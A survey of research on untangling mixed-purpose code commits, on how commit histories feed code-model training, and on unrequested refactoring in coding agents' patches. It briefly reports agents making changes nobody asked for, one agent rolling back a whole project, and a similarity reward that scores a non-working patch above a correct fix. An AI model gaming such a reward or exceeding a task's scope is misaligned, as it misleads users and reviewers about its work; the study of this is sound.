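Atomizer's advantage depends on its first step and its reviewer as well as on the language model. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the first step and gave the model the raw changes, accuracy fell to 48.1%, slightly below HD-GNN. Without the reviewer, accuracy was 51.2%. Replacing GPT-4o, the model in the main tests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the commits with the largest graphs, Atomizer still scored 57.6%, while HD-GNN fell to 41.4%.

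### Where the test data comes from

To score a method, researchers need commits whose correct division they know. They usually take commits that each seem to serve one purpose, merge several into an artificial tangled commit, and check whether the method can recover the originals. Each C# commit in the table combines two or three originals. A similar Java collection has more than 14,000 artificial commits, some made from as many as 32 originals.

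The choice of commits to merge affects how hard the test is. A change to a login page and a change to a date library are easy to tell apart because they share neither files nor names. To avoid such easy cases, Herzig and Zeller merged commits only if they were at most 14 days apart and met one of three conditions: they touched nearby packages, they touched files that had often changed together before, or the same author had made them one after the other. They still warned that the merged commits might not resemble real tangled ones.

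Lin and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They collected 800 series of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects. Each series had a single author and no more than 48 hours between neighbouring commits. They combined each series into one patch and kept the original commits as the reference for the correct split. They also built artificial patches with the same numbers of commits, but took each commit in a patch from a different series.

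They then ran a simple untangling program on both sets and gave it the correct number of groups each time. The program clusters hunks by their words and file paths. Its adjusted Rand index was 0.333 higher on average for the artificial patches, a large difference on a scale where 1 is perfect. But this result comes from a single program that depends heavily on shared words, and the difference might be smaller for a method that infers purposes.

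Lin and colleagues' realistic patches may also be easier to untangle than real tangled commits. In each case, a developer had already split the work into separate commits, which developers are probably more likely to do when the parts are easy to separate.

Developers can instead label their own work, as in Dias and colleagues' study. They know what they meant to do, and the tangling is real. But labelling takes so much effort that five of seven volunteers produced unusable data. Developers may also disagree about what counts as one task. Dias and colleagues mention a single fix that repairs two broken features, which some would call one task and others two.

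Experts who didn't write the code can also label real commits. Zhu and colleagues tested four methods on a small collection of such commits. The three older methods scored about 2–7 percentage points lower on its C# commits than on the artificial ones, but Atomizer scored higher, at 61.6% compared with 57.0%. The collection was designed to study hidden dependences, which suits a method that identifies purposes, so the result may not hold for ordinary commits.

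Lin and colleagues also gave their 800 patches to four coding agents and asked them to recreate a series of commits. The agents could read the project's files but not its history. GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent framework scored 0.46 on the adjusted Rand index. In the Claude Code framework, GLM-5 scored 0.43, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.31 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.29. Making one commit per file, regardless of what the code does, scored 0.34, which is higher than two of the four agents.

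Grouping by file works fairly well because changes to the same file often serve the same purpose. But in 35% of the patches, at least one file contained hunks from different commits, and about 60% of the original commits changed more than one file. Lin and colleagues found that agents often made similar mistakes, grouping unrelated hunks because they were in the same file or attaching a test to the nearest change when it belonged to another one. Hints about dependencies and the role of each hunk raised the scores of MiniMax and Kimi by 0.05–0.08 but made no real difference to the scores of the other two.

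A sensible grouping can still get a low score. The groupings from GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 matched each other more closely (0.59) than either matched the developers', which suggests that there is often more than one sensible way to divide the work. Lin and colleagues therefore added a check that doesn't use the developers' grouping. They undid one commit at a time and recorded which tests failed. If each commit is self-contained, a given test should fail only when one particular commit is missing. This was true of 91.7% of the failures for GPT-5.4's commits and 92.2% for the developers', on the 151 patches where the check was possible.

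### Keeping the code runnable between commits

Splitting a commit by purpose can leave the code broken between the resulting commits. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three changes. Change A adjusts how much the program logs, change B replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite` in a list of storage systems, and change C makes `sqlite` the default. If B is committed before C, the default is still `local`, which is no longer in the list. If C is committed first, the default is `sqlite`, which hasn't been added yet. The program fails to load in both cases, so B and C need to be in the same commit, while A can be separate.

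Developers can't test a version that doesn't load, which is a problem when they use `git bisect`. This command finds the commit that introduced a bug by repeatedly testing a version from the middle of the history and halving the range. For this reason, the Linux kernel project requires the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series.

Jiang and colleagues' method, RucTangle, has an agent read a tangled patch and the project's code, then propose an ordered list of commits with messages. RucTangle applies the commits one by one and, after each, checks whether pytest, a Python testing tool, can find and load the project's tests. The tests do not have to pass. If a version fails the check, RucTangle tries a different order, then lets the agent revise the plan up to twice. As a last resort, it merges neighbouring commits until the broken version disappears. None of these steps changes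 the finished code.

The researchers tested it on 131 patches that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 100 Python projects. The tool Armchr, listed below, also combines dependence analysis with a language model.

| Method | Median commits per patch | Histories with every version loadable | Tests that broke temporarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | not given here | 72.5% | 20.9% |
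| One commit per hunk | 21 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 6 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8 | 100% | 1.7% |

RucTangle's design guaranteed its 100%, because it makes the same check as the researchers and can always fall back on merging, as long as the finished patch loads. The last column gives the average share of tests that pass in the final version but go from passing to failing at some point along the way. It is better evidence because RucTangle never used those results to revise its commits. RucTangle also merged little, leaving only one of the 131 patches as a single commit. Jiang and colleagues tested their own Python adaptation of Atomizer, so the original might have done better or worse.

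Because nobody had labelled the agents' patches, the researchers measured only indirectly whether each commit serves one purpose. They took the tests that the whole patch made pass and checked which commit was responsible for each. On average, the commit responsible for the most tests accounted for 55% of them with RucTangle and 61–74% with the other methods. This suggests that RucTangle spreads the new behaviour over more commits, but the measure reveals little about cleanup, which usually doesn't make any test pass.

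Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the separated commits help another agent repair a bug. They collected 453 agent-written patches that broke previously working tests. Two models tried to repair each one three times, with and without the separated commits. An attempt succeeded if it fixed all the broken tests without breaking others.

| Commits provided | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
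| None | 26.9% | 30.8% |
| Armchr's | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Atomizer's | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| RucTangle's, with the `git bisect` result | 31.3% | 36.0% |

Only the RucTangle condition included the result of `git bisect`, which points to the commit that probably caused the failure. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of better commits from the effect of the bisect result. The smaller gains with Armchr and Atomizer are the best estimate of what separated commits contribute alone, since agents in those conditions didn't get the bisect result.

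The benefit also varied by model. On a sample of 150 patches with one attempt each, the success rate rose for MiMo-V2.6-Flash (from 29.3% to 36.0%) and Qwen3.7-Flash (from 50.0% to 53.3%). It stayed at 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and fell from 50.0% to 48.7% for GPT-6-Luna, a difference of two repairs. All six models fixed the original failures more often with RucTangle's commits, but five of them also broke other tests more often.

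Commit messages sometimes misled the agents. In one case, an agent had mistakenly deleted code that added line breaks to a program's help text, and RucTangle's message for that commit described the line breaks as redundant. The repairing agent found the deletion and proposed restoring the code several times, but it kept returning to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything.

RucTangle, like the other methods here, divides the patch and keeps every change in it. RefUntangle, which Tian and colleagues built for agents' patches, edits the patch instead.

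### Changes that no grouping can separate

Some commits have no correct partition. The line `end = start + size` from the earlier example belongs to both the fix and the rename, but a partition can put it in only one group. To separate the two tasks, someone would have to write the intermediate version, `stop = start + size`, which appears in neither the old code nor the new. EpiceaUntangler can recover that version only if the programmer saved the file between the two edits.

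Methods that work with whole hunks have a similar problem when neighbouring lines serve different purposes. Lin and colleagues found that 2.3% of the hunks in their patches contained lines from more than one of the original commits. The rate could be higher in real tangled commits, since the study's patches came from work that developers had managed to separate. RucTangle's agent can split a hunk into smaller pieces, but the pieces must add up to the same edits, so the agent can't recreate a version that the programmer overwrote.

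Code shared by two tasks is hard to assign to a commit, even when the tasks change separate lines. If a developer adds a helper function and uses it in both a bug fix and a new feature, the function belongs equally to both. It can go in whichever commit comes first, but then the later commit depends on it, and reverting the earlier commit will break the later one. The developer could also put the helper in a commit of its own, which keeps the two tasks apart but adds a commit that does nothing useful by itself.

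## How commit histories become training data

Code models learn from version histories at three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of examples of a particular job, such as changing code according to an instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Tangled commits can enter at every stage, and their effect depends on what the model has to predict and how developers filter the data.

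### Pretraining on files and commits

Much of the code used in pretraining has no commit history attached. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that The Stack, for example, is a snapshot of about 3 terabytes of source files. Such files don't record which lines changed together, so a model can't learn anything about tangling from them.

Other model developers add commits directly to the training data. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 74 million commits, or about 100 billion tokens, from 140,000 GitHub repositories. The model gets a commit message, the project's README, its directory structure and five relevant files, and predicts which files the commit changed and how. A repository qualified if it had at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. These criteria select popular and active projects, which may still have tangled commits.

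Suppose the programmer with the missing search result had committed three changes to `pages.py` with the message "Fix missing last result on each page": the corrected `stop` line, the new name `html` and the new spacing in `count_pages`. Training on this commit makes all three changes more likely, given the message and the old code, because nothing in the data marks which line the message describes. One commit has almost no effect. But if a tenth of similar fixes in the data include a rename, a model that fits the data well will add a rename to about a tenth of the fixes it writes in the same format. It may also learn when to expect one, such as when the old code has a variable named `tmp`.

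Muennighoff and colleagues included some of their commit data in the pretraining of StarCoder, a code model, with each commit written as the old file, the message and the new file. Most of each new file is a copy of the old one, so the model mainly learns from this data to copy lines unchanged.

StarCoder seems to make better use of what it learned from commits when the prompt is laid out like a commit. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it on bug repair in six programming languages, and it fixed 30.5% of the bugs with prompts in that format but 13.4% with ordinary prompts. They did not check whether the commit format also led to more unrelated changes.

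Pull requests can preserve more of how the author divided the work into commits. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) describes a side experiment that continued pretraining a small Llama model on 500 billion tokens, mostly from pull requests. If a pull request cited an issue, the model saw the issue and the code, then had to predict the description and the commits with their messages. A programmer's separate cleanup commit therefore kept its own message, and the model could learn that the cleanup was a separate task.

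### Fine-tuning on messages and patches

In fine-tuning, the commit message usually stands in for a user's request. If a commit contains a fix, a rename and new spacing, but its message mentions only the fix, the commit becomes an example of a correct answer to a request for one change. In *Can It Edit?* (2023), training scores the model only on the code after the commit, which includes all three changes.

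*Coeditor* (2023) instead uses commits to train a model to predict each change to a function, or to another region of code, from earlier changes in the same commit. Because a commit doesn't record the order of its edits, the dataset orders them as if programmers worked from top to bottom and changed an imported file before the files that import it. In the original search-results patch, the model would have to predict the spacing change in `count_pages` after seeing the fix in `show_page`, which would teach it that fixing one function leads to reformatting the next. It would then have to predict that the home page should request five results instead of six, which would teach it a real connection between two changes.

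### What CommitPack's filters remove

Muennighoff and colleagues built CommitPack from records of more than 145 million GitHub commits made up to 2016. They kept commits that had a suitable license or none and that changed only one file, because they found changes to several files too complicated. They also wanted specific messages, so they dropped commits whose message was a stock phrase such as "update" or "initial commit". CommitPack holds 57.7 million commits in almost 4 terabytes.

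CommitPackFT, the subset of CommitPack meant for fine-tuning, has 702,062 commits (1.2% of CommitPack) and takes up about 2 gigabytes. Most of the extra rules used to select these commits concern the subject line of the message or the length of the code. None checks whether the patch contains changes that the message leaves out.

| Rule | Tangled commits it removes | Tangled commits that survive |
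|---|---|---|
| Only one changed file | Those spread over several files | Those with several purposes in one file |
| Old and new versions of the file total 50–768 tokens | Those in longer files | Those in short files |
| Subject has at least five words and starts with a listed verb | Those with subjects such as "Various fixes" | Those whose subject names one of several changes |
| No issue number in the subject | Those that cite two bug reports by number | The same mixture without the numbers |

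The single-file rule removes the full search-results patch, which changes three files. It would also remove a clean fix that comes with a test in another file. The version that makes all three changes in `pages.py` passes every rule. So does a pure cleanup commit with an accurate message, since the list of verbs includes "refactor", "rename", "reformat" and "untangle". Such a commit is useful training data because it pairs cleanup with a request for cleanup.

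The filters probably lower the rate of tangling, since such short files leave little room for extra changes. The median CommitPackFT patch adds and removes only four lines in total. But nobody seems to have measured the rate, and the earlier counts don't directly apply here. Herzig and Zeller, for example, studied only commits whose messages cited an issue report, many of which CommitPackFT excludes.

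Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that CommitPackFT "likely taught" their model, OctoCoder, to make small, targeted changes. Their evidence is that StarCoder fixed 30.4% of the Python bugs after fine-tuning on CommitPackFT and a set of chat dialogues, compared with 23.1% after fine-tuning on the dialogues alone. This suggests that the commits helped with repair, but it doesn't show that the edits got smaller, because the test checks only whether the repaired function works.

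Later projects still use these collections. *Robust Learning of Diverse Code Edits* (2025) includes 127,000 examples from CommitPackFT in its fine-tuning data, and *Diff Diffusion* (2026) uses 87 billion tokens of changes from CommitPack for pretraining.

### Filters that examine the changes

Some newer filters use a language model. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) first removes commits that consist mainly of formatting or very simple edits, such as one-line changes. It then uses a model to classify whether each remaining patch makes a functional change, such as a bug fix or a new feature. This leaves 73,762 examples. The three-change commit would probably pass, because it contains a real fix and isn't mainly formatting. A commit with only the corrected `stop` line could fail for being too simple, so this filter may favor tangled fixes over clean ones.

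*Next Edit Prediction* (2025) addresses tangling more directly. It uses commits from CommitPackFT that contain at least two separate edits, and notes that many of these combine unrelated edits, such as a typo fix and a refactored function. A language model processes the edits in order and classifies whether the last one follows logically from the others. This could separate the home page change from the spacing change in `count_pages`. However, the dataset also excludes every commit that deletes a line, which removes both of those changes and nearly all renames before the model is applied.

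### Reinforcement learning on pull requests

For the main part of SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues turned GitHub pull requests into practice tasks. They collected merged pull requests from 2015 to August 2024 and removed those that were made by bots, empty or extremely large. They also removed a pull request if their filters rejected all its hunks, for example because they only updated version numbers. A pull request with one acceptable hunk could therefore stay, with all its other hunks. This left about 11 million pull requests, and they selected those linked to a bug report.

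The model's prompt contained the bug report, every file that the human patch changed, and some relevant files that the patch left unchanged. In earlier experiments, the prompt had contained only the changed files, so editing all of them was always correct, and the models learned to edit every file they were given. Wei and colleagues added the unchanged files for this reason.

Each answer was a set of edits, which the researchers converted into a patch and compared with the human one. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the textual similarity of the two patches, from 0 to 1, as calculated by `SequenceMatcher` in Python's standard library. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the 16.

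The human reference patch covered the whole pull request, so if a programmer had put the fix and the cleanup in separate commits, the patch combined them. The model saw only the bug report, so it wasn't asked to do the cleanup, but it could still gain points by guessing those changes.

A simplified calculation shows how. Count whole lines and let similarity be

2M / T,

where M is the number of matching lines and T is the total number of lines in both patches. Suppose the reference patch has 10 lines, of which 6 are the fix and 4 are cleanup. The bare fix has 6 lines and all of them match, so it scores 2 × 6 / (10 + 6) = 0.75. If the model adds two of the reference's cleanup lines and one stray line, the score rises to 2 × 8 / (10 + 9) = 0.84. If it instead adds four lines that match nothing, the score falls to 2 × 6 / (10 + 10) = 0.60.

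The table compares this score with a reward that depends only on tests, assuming that the cleanup breaks nothing and that all six lines of the fix are necessary.

| Model's patch | Similarity | Tests only |
|---|---|---|
| The bare fix | 0.75 | 1 |
| The fix, two matching cleanup lines and one stray line | 0.84 | 1 |
| The fix and four unmatched lines | 0.60 | 1 |
| Five of the six fix lines and all the cleanup | 0.95 | 0 |
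| An exact copy of the reference | 1.00 | 1 |

The fourth patch doesn't fix the bug, yet it scores higher on similarity than the bare fix. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that because the reward compares text rather than behavior, it may also discourage the model from finding a different solution that works equally well.

Adding lines to the bare fix raises the similarity score only if more than 37.5% of them are in the reference. (In general, the threshold is M/T, or half the current score.) Deliberate cleanup can therefore raise or lower the score. If the reference contained only the six lines of the fix, the bare fix would score 1.00, and adding the same three lines would reduce this to 2 × 6 / (6 + 9) = 0.80.

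Adding the cleanup raises a model's reward by about 0.09 if the reference is tangled and lowers it by 0.20 if the reference is clean. A model that couldn't tell which kind of reference it would be scored against would gain on average only if more than about 68% of references contained the cleanup. In Herbold and colleagues' data, labellers agreed that only 7.8% of bug-fixing commits contained a refactoring. Pull requests may contain refactorings more often, but SWE-RL's reward probably discourages them in most cases. It can still encourage cleanup that is easy to predict from the old code, such as removing an unused import.

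Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, the bare fix in the example would score 0. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training because real patches vary too much to reproduce exactly. When the researchers gave the models the right files to edit, the model trained with the exact-match reward solved 29.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 tasks, while the model trained with the similarity reward solved 34.8%.

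A reward based only on tests gives the same score to a six-line fix and a sixty-line patch that also renames half the variables, as long as both pass. Extra changes affect the score only if they break something a test covers or happen to help a test pass. The human patch does not directly affect the score, although the tests may have come from the same pull request. Developers who want smaller patches have to add a separate reward for them.

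Running tests also requires a runnable copy of each project. Wei and colleagues chose textual similarity partly because running real projects takes a lot of resources and many have no ready environment. They planned to add execution later.

### AgentPack and the scope of agents' edits

The next source of training data is the work of coding agents. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1.8 million edits that Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor Agent made together with human programmers in public GitHub projects between April and early October 2025. The researchers identified the edits by the signatures agents leave, such as a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author.

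Zi and colleagues criticize earlier collections because human-written commits mix unrelated edits and have short messages. In an early abstract, when their own collection had 1.3 million edits, they also wrote that changes made with agents tend to be "more narrowly scoped" and to have clearer goals. The current version omits these words. In it, they use descriptions of the edits to classify a sample by type, allowing several labels per edit, but they don't report how many edits serve more than one purpose.

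One example from Zi and colleagues is a clearly tangled Claude Code commit. It adds a search integration for two workplace tools, updates a default message, fixes type and style problems across several servers, and makes the handling of login cookies consistent. The researchers label it a bug fix, a new feature and a refactoring.

Unlike "Fix missing last result on each page", the message for that commit lists all the changes. A model trained on it learns to make several changes when the instruction asks for several, which is what a user would want. But agents write these descriptions, and AgentPack doesn't include the programmer's original prompt. If the programmer had asked only for the search integration, the training example would present the other changes as requested too. For Codex, the patch covers the whole pull request and may include later commits by other people, and the description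 might not mention them.

AgentPack's edits are much larger than those in CommitPackFT. The table gives medians.

| Collection | Files | Lines added and removed | Message length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPack | 2 | 81 | 383 characters |
| CommitPackFT | 1 | 4 | 43 characters |

AgentPack and CommitPackFT are a poor basis for comparing tangling in agents' and humans' commits, because CommitPackFT's filters produce much of the difference between them. CommitPackFT includes a human commit only if it changed one file and the file's old and new versions together had no more than 768 tokens. AgentPack has no such limits. Zi and colleagues note that agents' edits are still more complex per file, but dividing by the number of files doesn't correct for CommitPackFT's limit on length.

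Size is also a poor measure of how many purposes a patch has. A new feature with its tests can take 81 lines and serve one purpose, and new features are the most common type of change in AgentPack. In the search-results example, correcting the `stop` line and correcting the spacing in the first line of `count_pages` each remove one line and add another. Together they make a four-line patch, the median size in CommitPackFT, with two purposes. A fair comparison would need unfiltered human and agent commits from similar projects, labelled by purpose.

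Fine-tuning on AgentPack often gave better results than fine-tuning on human commits. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder model had a 50% success rate on Python bug repair after fine-tuning on AgentPack, compared with 45% after fine-tuning on the human data from *Can It Edit?* and 39% without fine-tuning. On a broader test of code editing, the model scored 43% with AgentPack and 42% with the human data. A small Qwen model gained nothing from AgentPack on either test. The collections also differ in age, size and the detail of their messages, and Zi and colleagues did not test these factors separately, so the gains can't be attributed to better-focused edits.

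### Experiments on cleaner commits

No published experiment appears to have compared the patches written by code-writing models trained on tangled versus untangled versions of the same commits. Several similar studies clean the data in other ways or train other kinds of models.

Muennighoff and colleagues replaced randomly chosen fine-tuning examples with ones selected by hand for quality, including 453 commits. OctoCoder's average score on their Python tests fell from 37.2% to 34.2%, although a second model did better with the hand-picked set. The researchers did not select specifically for single-purpose commits, and the hand-picked set was much smaller than the random one.

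*On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (2021) found that models write better commit messages when their training data excludes messages that are trivial or written by bots. Those models describe code changes rather than make them, and the noise excluded from their data wasn't tangling. *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets* (2025) addresses tangling, but in data for models that predict which methods have bugs.

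Jiang and colleagues gave separated commits to agents that were repairing bugs, but they didn't train a model on such commits.

A direct experiment looks feasible on a small scale. Herbold and colleagues labelled 3,498 bug fixes, only somewhat fewer than the 5,000 commits that Muennighoff and colleagues used to fine-tune OctoCoder. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the full patches and another on the fixes alone, after repairing any code that needed the removed lines to run.

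### Agents' commits in later histories

CommitPack ends in 2016 and SWE-RL's pull requests end in August 2024, both before the release of the three agents in AgentPack. Anyone who collects GitHub commits now will also collect agents' work. Jiang and colleagues cite a statement by Google that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026 and that engineers reviewed it. Most of that code is not public, but AI's share of the code in other histories could become similarly large.

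Developers who try to leave agents' commits out of training data would miss many of them. Zi and colleagues point out that programmers can turn off the signatures that agents leave in commits, and that only some ways of using Cursor leave one. SWE-RL's bot filter looks for words such as "dependabot" in the title, description or username, so it would miss an agent's change submitted under a programmer's name.

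People select what enters the history, at least in projects where someone reviews changes before merging them. If a reviewer accepts an agent's fix along with a rename that nobody requested, the commit looks much like a human commit containing a drive-by change. A model later trained on that history would learn from both in the same way, whether or not agents first learned to make unrequested changes from human commits.

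## Unrequested refactoring in agents' patches

Agents and people are easiest to compare on the same tasks, and issue-resolution benchmarks allow this because they include human-written reference patches. Tian and colleagues used one such benchmark to count how often agents add refactoring while resolving an issue. They found that agents refactored less often than the human programmers, although their paper opens with two pull requests in which maintainers objected to an agent's oversized changes.

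### The count

The study covers the 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench, a version of SWE-bench for several programming languages. The benchmark's public repository contains patches for these issues from three agent frameworks (SWE-agent, OpenHands and Agentless), each combined with twelve language models from 2024 and 2025. Of the resulting 4,608 attempts, 441 produced an empty patch and another 474 produced a patch that couldn't be applied to the project's files.

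Tian and colleagues read the issues and confirmed that each was mainly a request for a bug fix, a new feature or an improvement to a feature. They ran RefactoringMiner, which compares the structure of Java code before and after a change and recognizes more than 100 kinds of refactoring. They counted every refactoring the tool found as tangled, since no issue was mainly a request for refactoring.

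The researchers excluded two patches because they distorted the results so much. In both, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro had rolled back the entire jackson-databind project to an older version, changing 476 files in one case. RefactoringMiner reported 1,122 refactorings in these two patches, nearly half as many as in the other 3,691 patches combined.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 3,691 | 128 |
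| Patches with refactoring | 791 (21.43%) | 47 (36.72%) |
| Refactorings per patch | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Refactorings per patch that has any | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Kinds of refactoring | 73 | 46 |

The human rate is much higher than the 7.8% of bug-fixing commits in which Herbold and colleagues' labellers agreed on a refactoring in production code. Some of the benchmark's issues are feature requests, which probably need more restructuring than bug fixes. RefactoringMiner also reports changes that a human labeller might consider part of the fix. For example, if a new feature requires an extra input to an existing method, the tool reports an "Add Parameter" refactoring. The 21% and the 37% therefore both include refactorings that nobody requested but the task needed.

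The gap between agents and humans is also less certain than the reported decimals imply. With 128 human patches, the usual 95% margin of error on the human rate is about eight percentage points in either direction. The agents' rate also includes patches that failed to solve the issue, and an agent that completes only half of a fix may skip the restructuring that the other half would have required.

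Tian and colleagues found 73 kinds of refactoring in the agents' patches and 46 in the humans', and they conclude that agents use a broader range. But the agents' patches contained 2,429 refactorings and the humans' only 224, and a larger sample will usually include more rare kinds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches allow a fairer comparison because they contained 230 refactorings, close to the human total. Those were of 50 kinds, about the same variety as in the human patches.

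### Frameworks and models

All three frameworks ran the same twelve models on the same issues, but their results differ considerably.

| Framework | Patches with refactoring | Refactorings per patch | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 25.85% | 1.19 | 73 |
| Agentless | 22.04% | 0.38 | 35 |
| OpenHands | 14.68% | 0.26 | 36 |

SWE-agent produced 70% of the refactorings. Tian and colleagues suggest that this is because SWE-agent gives the model more freedom, whereas Agentless takes the model through fixed steps of finding the faulty code, writing a patch and checking it. But OpenHands also lets the model choose its own steps, and it had the lowest refactoring rate of the three. Something else in the design must matter, such as the instructions or the editing tools, but the study didn't test these separately.

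The models vary even more.

| Model | Patches with refactoring | Refactorings per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.78% | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.48% | 0.74 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking | 24.92% | 1.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.91% | 0.57 |
| o3-mini (high) | 21.51% | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.88% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 20.82% | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.20% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.33% | 0.61 |
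| o1 | 17.83% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.20% | 0.77 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 11.46% | 0.17 |

No model reached the human rate of 36.72%, although the top two came close to the lower edge of that rate's margin of error. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not refactor consistently more or less than others. ByteDance's reasoning model, Doubao 1.5 Thinking, refactored more than twice as often as Doubao 1.5 Pro, but DeepSeek's two models refactored at nearly the same rate as each other.

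All twelve models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for models released in 2026. Jiang and colleagues studied more recent patches, from Claude Opus 4.6, but didn't count refactorings or check whether anyone had asked for them.

### What agents and humans refactor

Agents most often used Extract Variable, which names part of a longer expression, while humans most often used Extract Method, which moves a piece of code into its own method. Both refactorings can be applied to a simplified version of the search-results code.

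```
Before
      return render(items[start:start + size])

After Extract Variable
      rows = items[start:start + size]
      return render(rows)

After Extract Method
      return render(page_rows(items, start, size))

  def page_rows(items, start, size):
      return items[start:start + size]
```

Extract Variable changes only code inside one function. Extract Method adds a function that other code can call, so a reviewer has to consider its name, inputs and whether it belongs there.

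Of the 128 human patches, 18 used Extract Method and 11 (9%) used Extract Variable. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Extract Variable in 45 of its 344 patches and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 40 of 309, about 13% for each. Both models used Extract Variable more often than humans did, although they refactored less often overall.

Add Parameter was also common in agents' patches, and SWE-agent's patches often showed Move Class, which normally means a class has moved to a different part of the project. At least one of these moves was an editing accident, as the Gson example below shows.

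### Whether the human refactored too

Tian and colleagues also compared each agent patch with the reference patch for the same issue.

| Who refactored | Agent patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 398 | 10.78% |
| Only the agent | 393 | 10.65% |
| Only the human | 942 | 25.52% |
| Neither | 1,958 | 53.05% |

The paper adds up the first three rows and reports that 46.95% of patches "contain at least one tangled refactoring". This total includes cases in which only the human refactored, which make up more than half of it. The agents' own rate is 21.43%.

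The table also shows that agents refactored more often on issues where humans did. When the reference patch contained a refactoring, 30% of the agents' patches did too (398 of 1,340). When it didn't, the share was 17% (393 of 2,351). Some of the agents' refactoring therefore probably came from the task itself, either because the fix required restructuring or because the task was large. The refactorings in the two patches may differ, since the table records only whether each patch contained any.

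In 393 cases, half of the agents' patches with refactoring, only the agent refactored. These refactorings are the most likely to be unnecessary, because a human resolved the same issue without any refactoring that the tool could detect. But an agent that chose a different solution may have needed a refactoring that the human's solution didn't.

This comparison also doesn't show where agents' refactoring comes from, since a model could have learned the tendency from human commits and still refactor less often than humans.

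### Refactoring and failed patches

Tian and colleagues investigated whether refactoring could cause an agent's patch to fail. They used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once, to study whether the patch's Java code compiled and whether the patch solved the issue, meaning that it passed all the benchmark's tests. They controlled for the issue's difficulty, type and length, the framework and language model, the size of the patch, and how far it overlapped with the reference patch.

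The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 0.42 means that patches with refactoring had 0.42 times the odds of compiling that otherwise similar patches had without it. If half of the patches without refactoring compiled, their odds would be 1. The odds with refactoring would then be 0.42, which corresponds to a chance of

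0.42 / (1 + 0.42) ≈ 30%.

| Factor | Compiles | Solves the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Any refactoring | 0.42 | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Refactoring of a method | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Refactoring of a class | 0.57 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) |
| Refactoring of a local variable | 1.25 (not significant) | 1.37 (not significant) |
| Refactoring that removes something | 2.50 | 4.56 |

Patches with refactoring were much less likely to compile than patches without it, but about as likely to solve the issue. This is surprising because a Java patch that doesn't compile can't pass any tests. One possible explanation is that most of the patches that failed to compile would have failed the tests even if they had compiled.

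The agents' most common refactoring, Extract Variable, changes a local variable, and such changes had no clear connection with failure. The poor results came from refactorings of methods, such as Extract Method and Add Parameter. Refactorings that remove something went with better results, but these figures come from only 114 patches. The odds ratios in the last four rows come from one model, so they multiply when several apply. Removing a parameter from a method presumably counts as both a removal and a method change, which gives an estimated odds ratio of 4.56 × 0.22 ≈ 1.0 for solving the issue, about the same as for a patch with no refactoring.

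An issue in jackson-databind shows how a method refactoring can break a patch. The task was to let a class update an existing object, and the working solution kept the two-parameter `deserialize` method and added a version with three. Of 34 agent patches, 24 compiled and 22 solved the issue. Three of the patches that didn't compile contained method refactorings. In one of these, Agentless with Qwen2.5-72B added the third parameter to the existing method. The patch didn't compile because Java requires this class to have the two-parameter version. The agent made the change because it needed the extra parameter, not to tidy the code.

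These results are associations, and several things other than refactoring could explain them, because agents were not randomly assigned to refactor or not. Difficult issues may lead to both more restructuring and more errors, and the analysis sorts issues into only three levels of difficulty. It also treats the 3,691 patches as independent, although up to 36 of them address the same issue and may share its problems, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

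Controlling for patch size can hide part of the harm that refactoring does. If refactoring makes patches longer, and longer patches fail more often, comparing only patches of similar length leaves out the failures that the extra length causes.

How RefactoringMiner detects refactorings may also explain some of the association. If an agent accidentally pastes one class into another class's file, the tool can report a moved class, and the mistake also stops the code from compiling. The analysis then counts this as a failed refactoring, though the agent never attempted one.

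The outcome measure has errors too. Of the 128 human reference patches, 17 fail the benchmark's own tests, so a correct agent patch could also fail them.

### Removing unnecessary refactorings

In response, Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle, a tool that tries to remove or repair the refactorings in a finished agent patch. A language model does this in two steps.

In the first step, the model receives the issue, the patch and RefactoringMiner's list of refactorings, and classifies each refactoring by whether it is necessary and whether it is safe. A refactoring is necessary if the fix can't work without it, and unnecessary if it is cleanup unrelated to the fix. It is safe if the agent carried it out correctly, for example by updating every place that calls a changed method.

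| | Safe | Unsafe |
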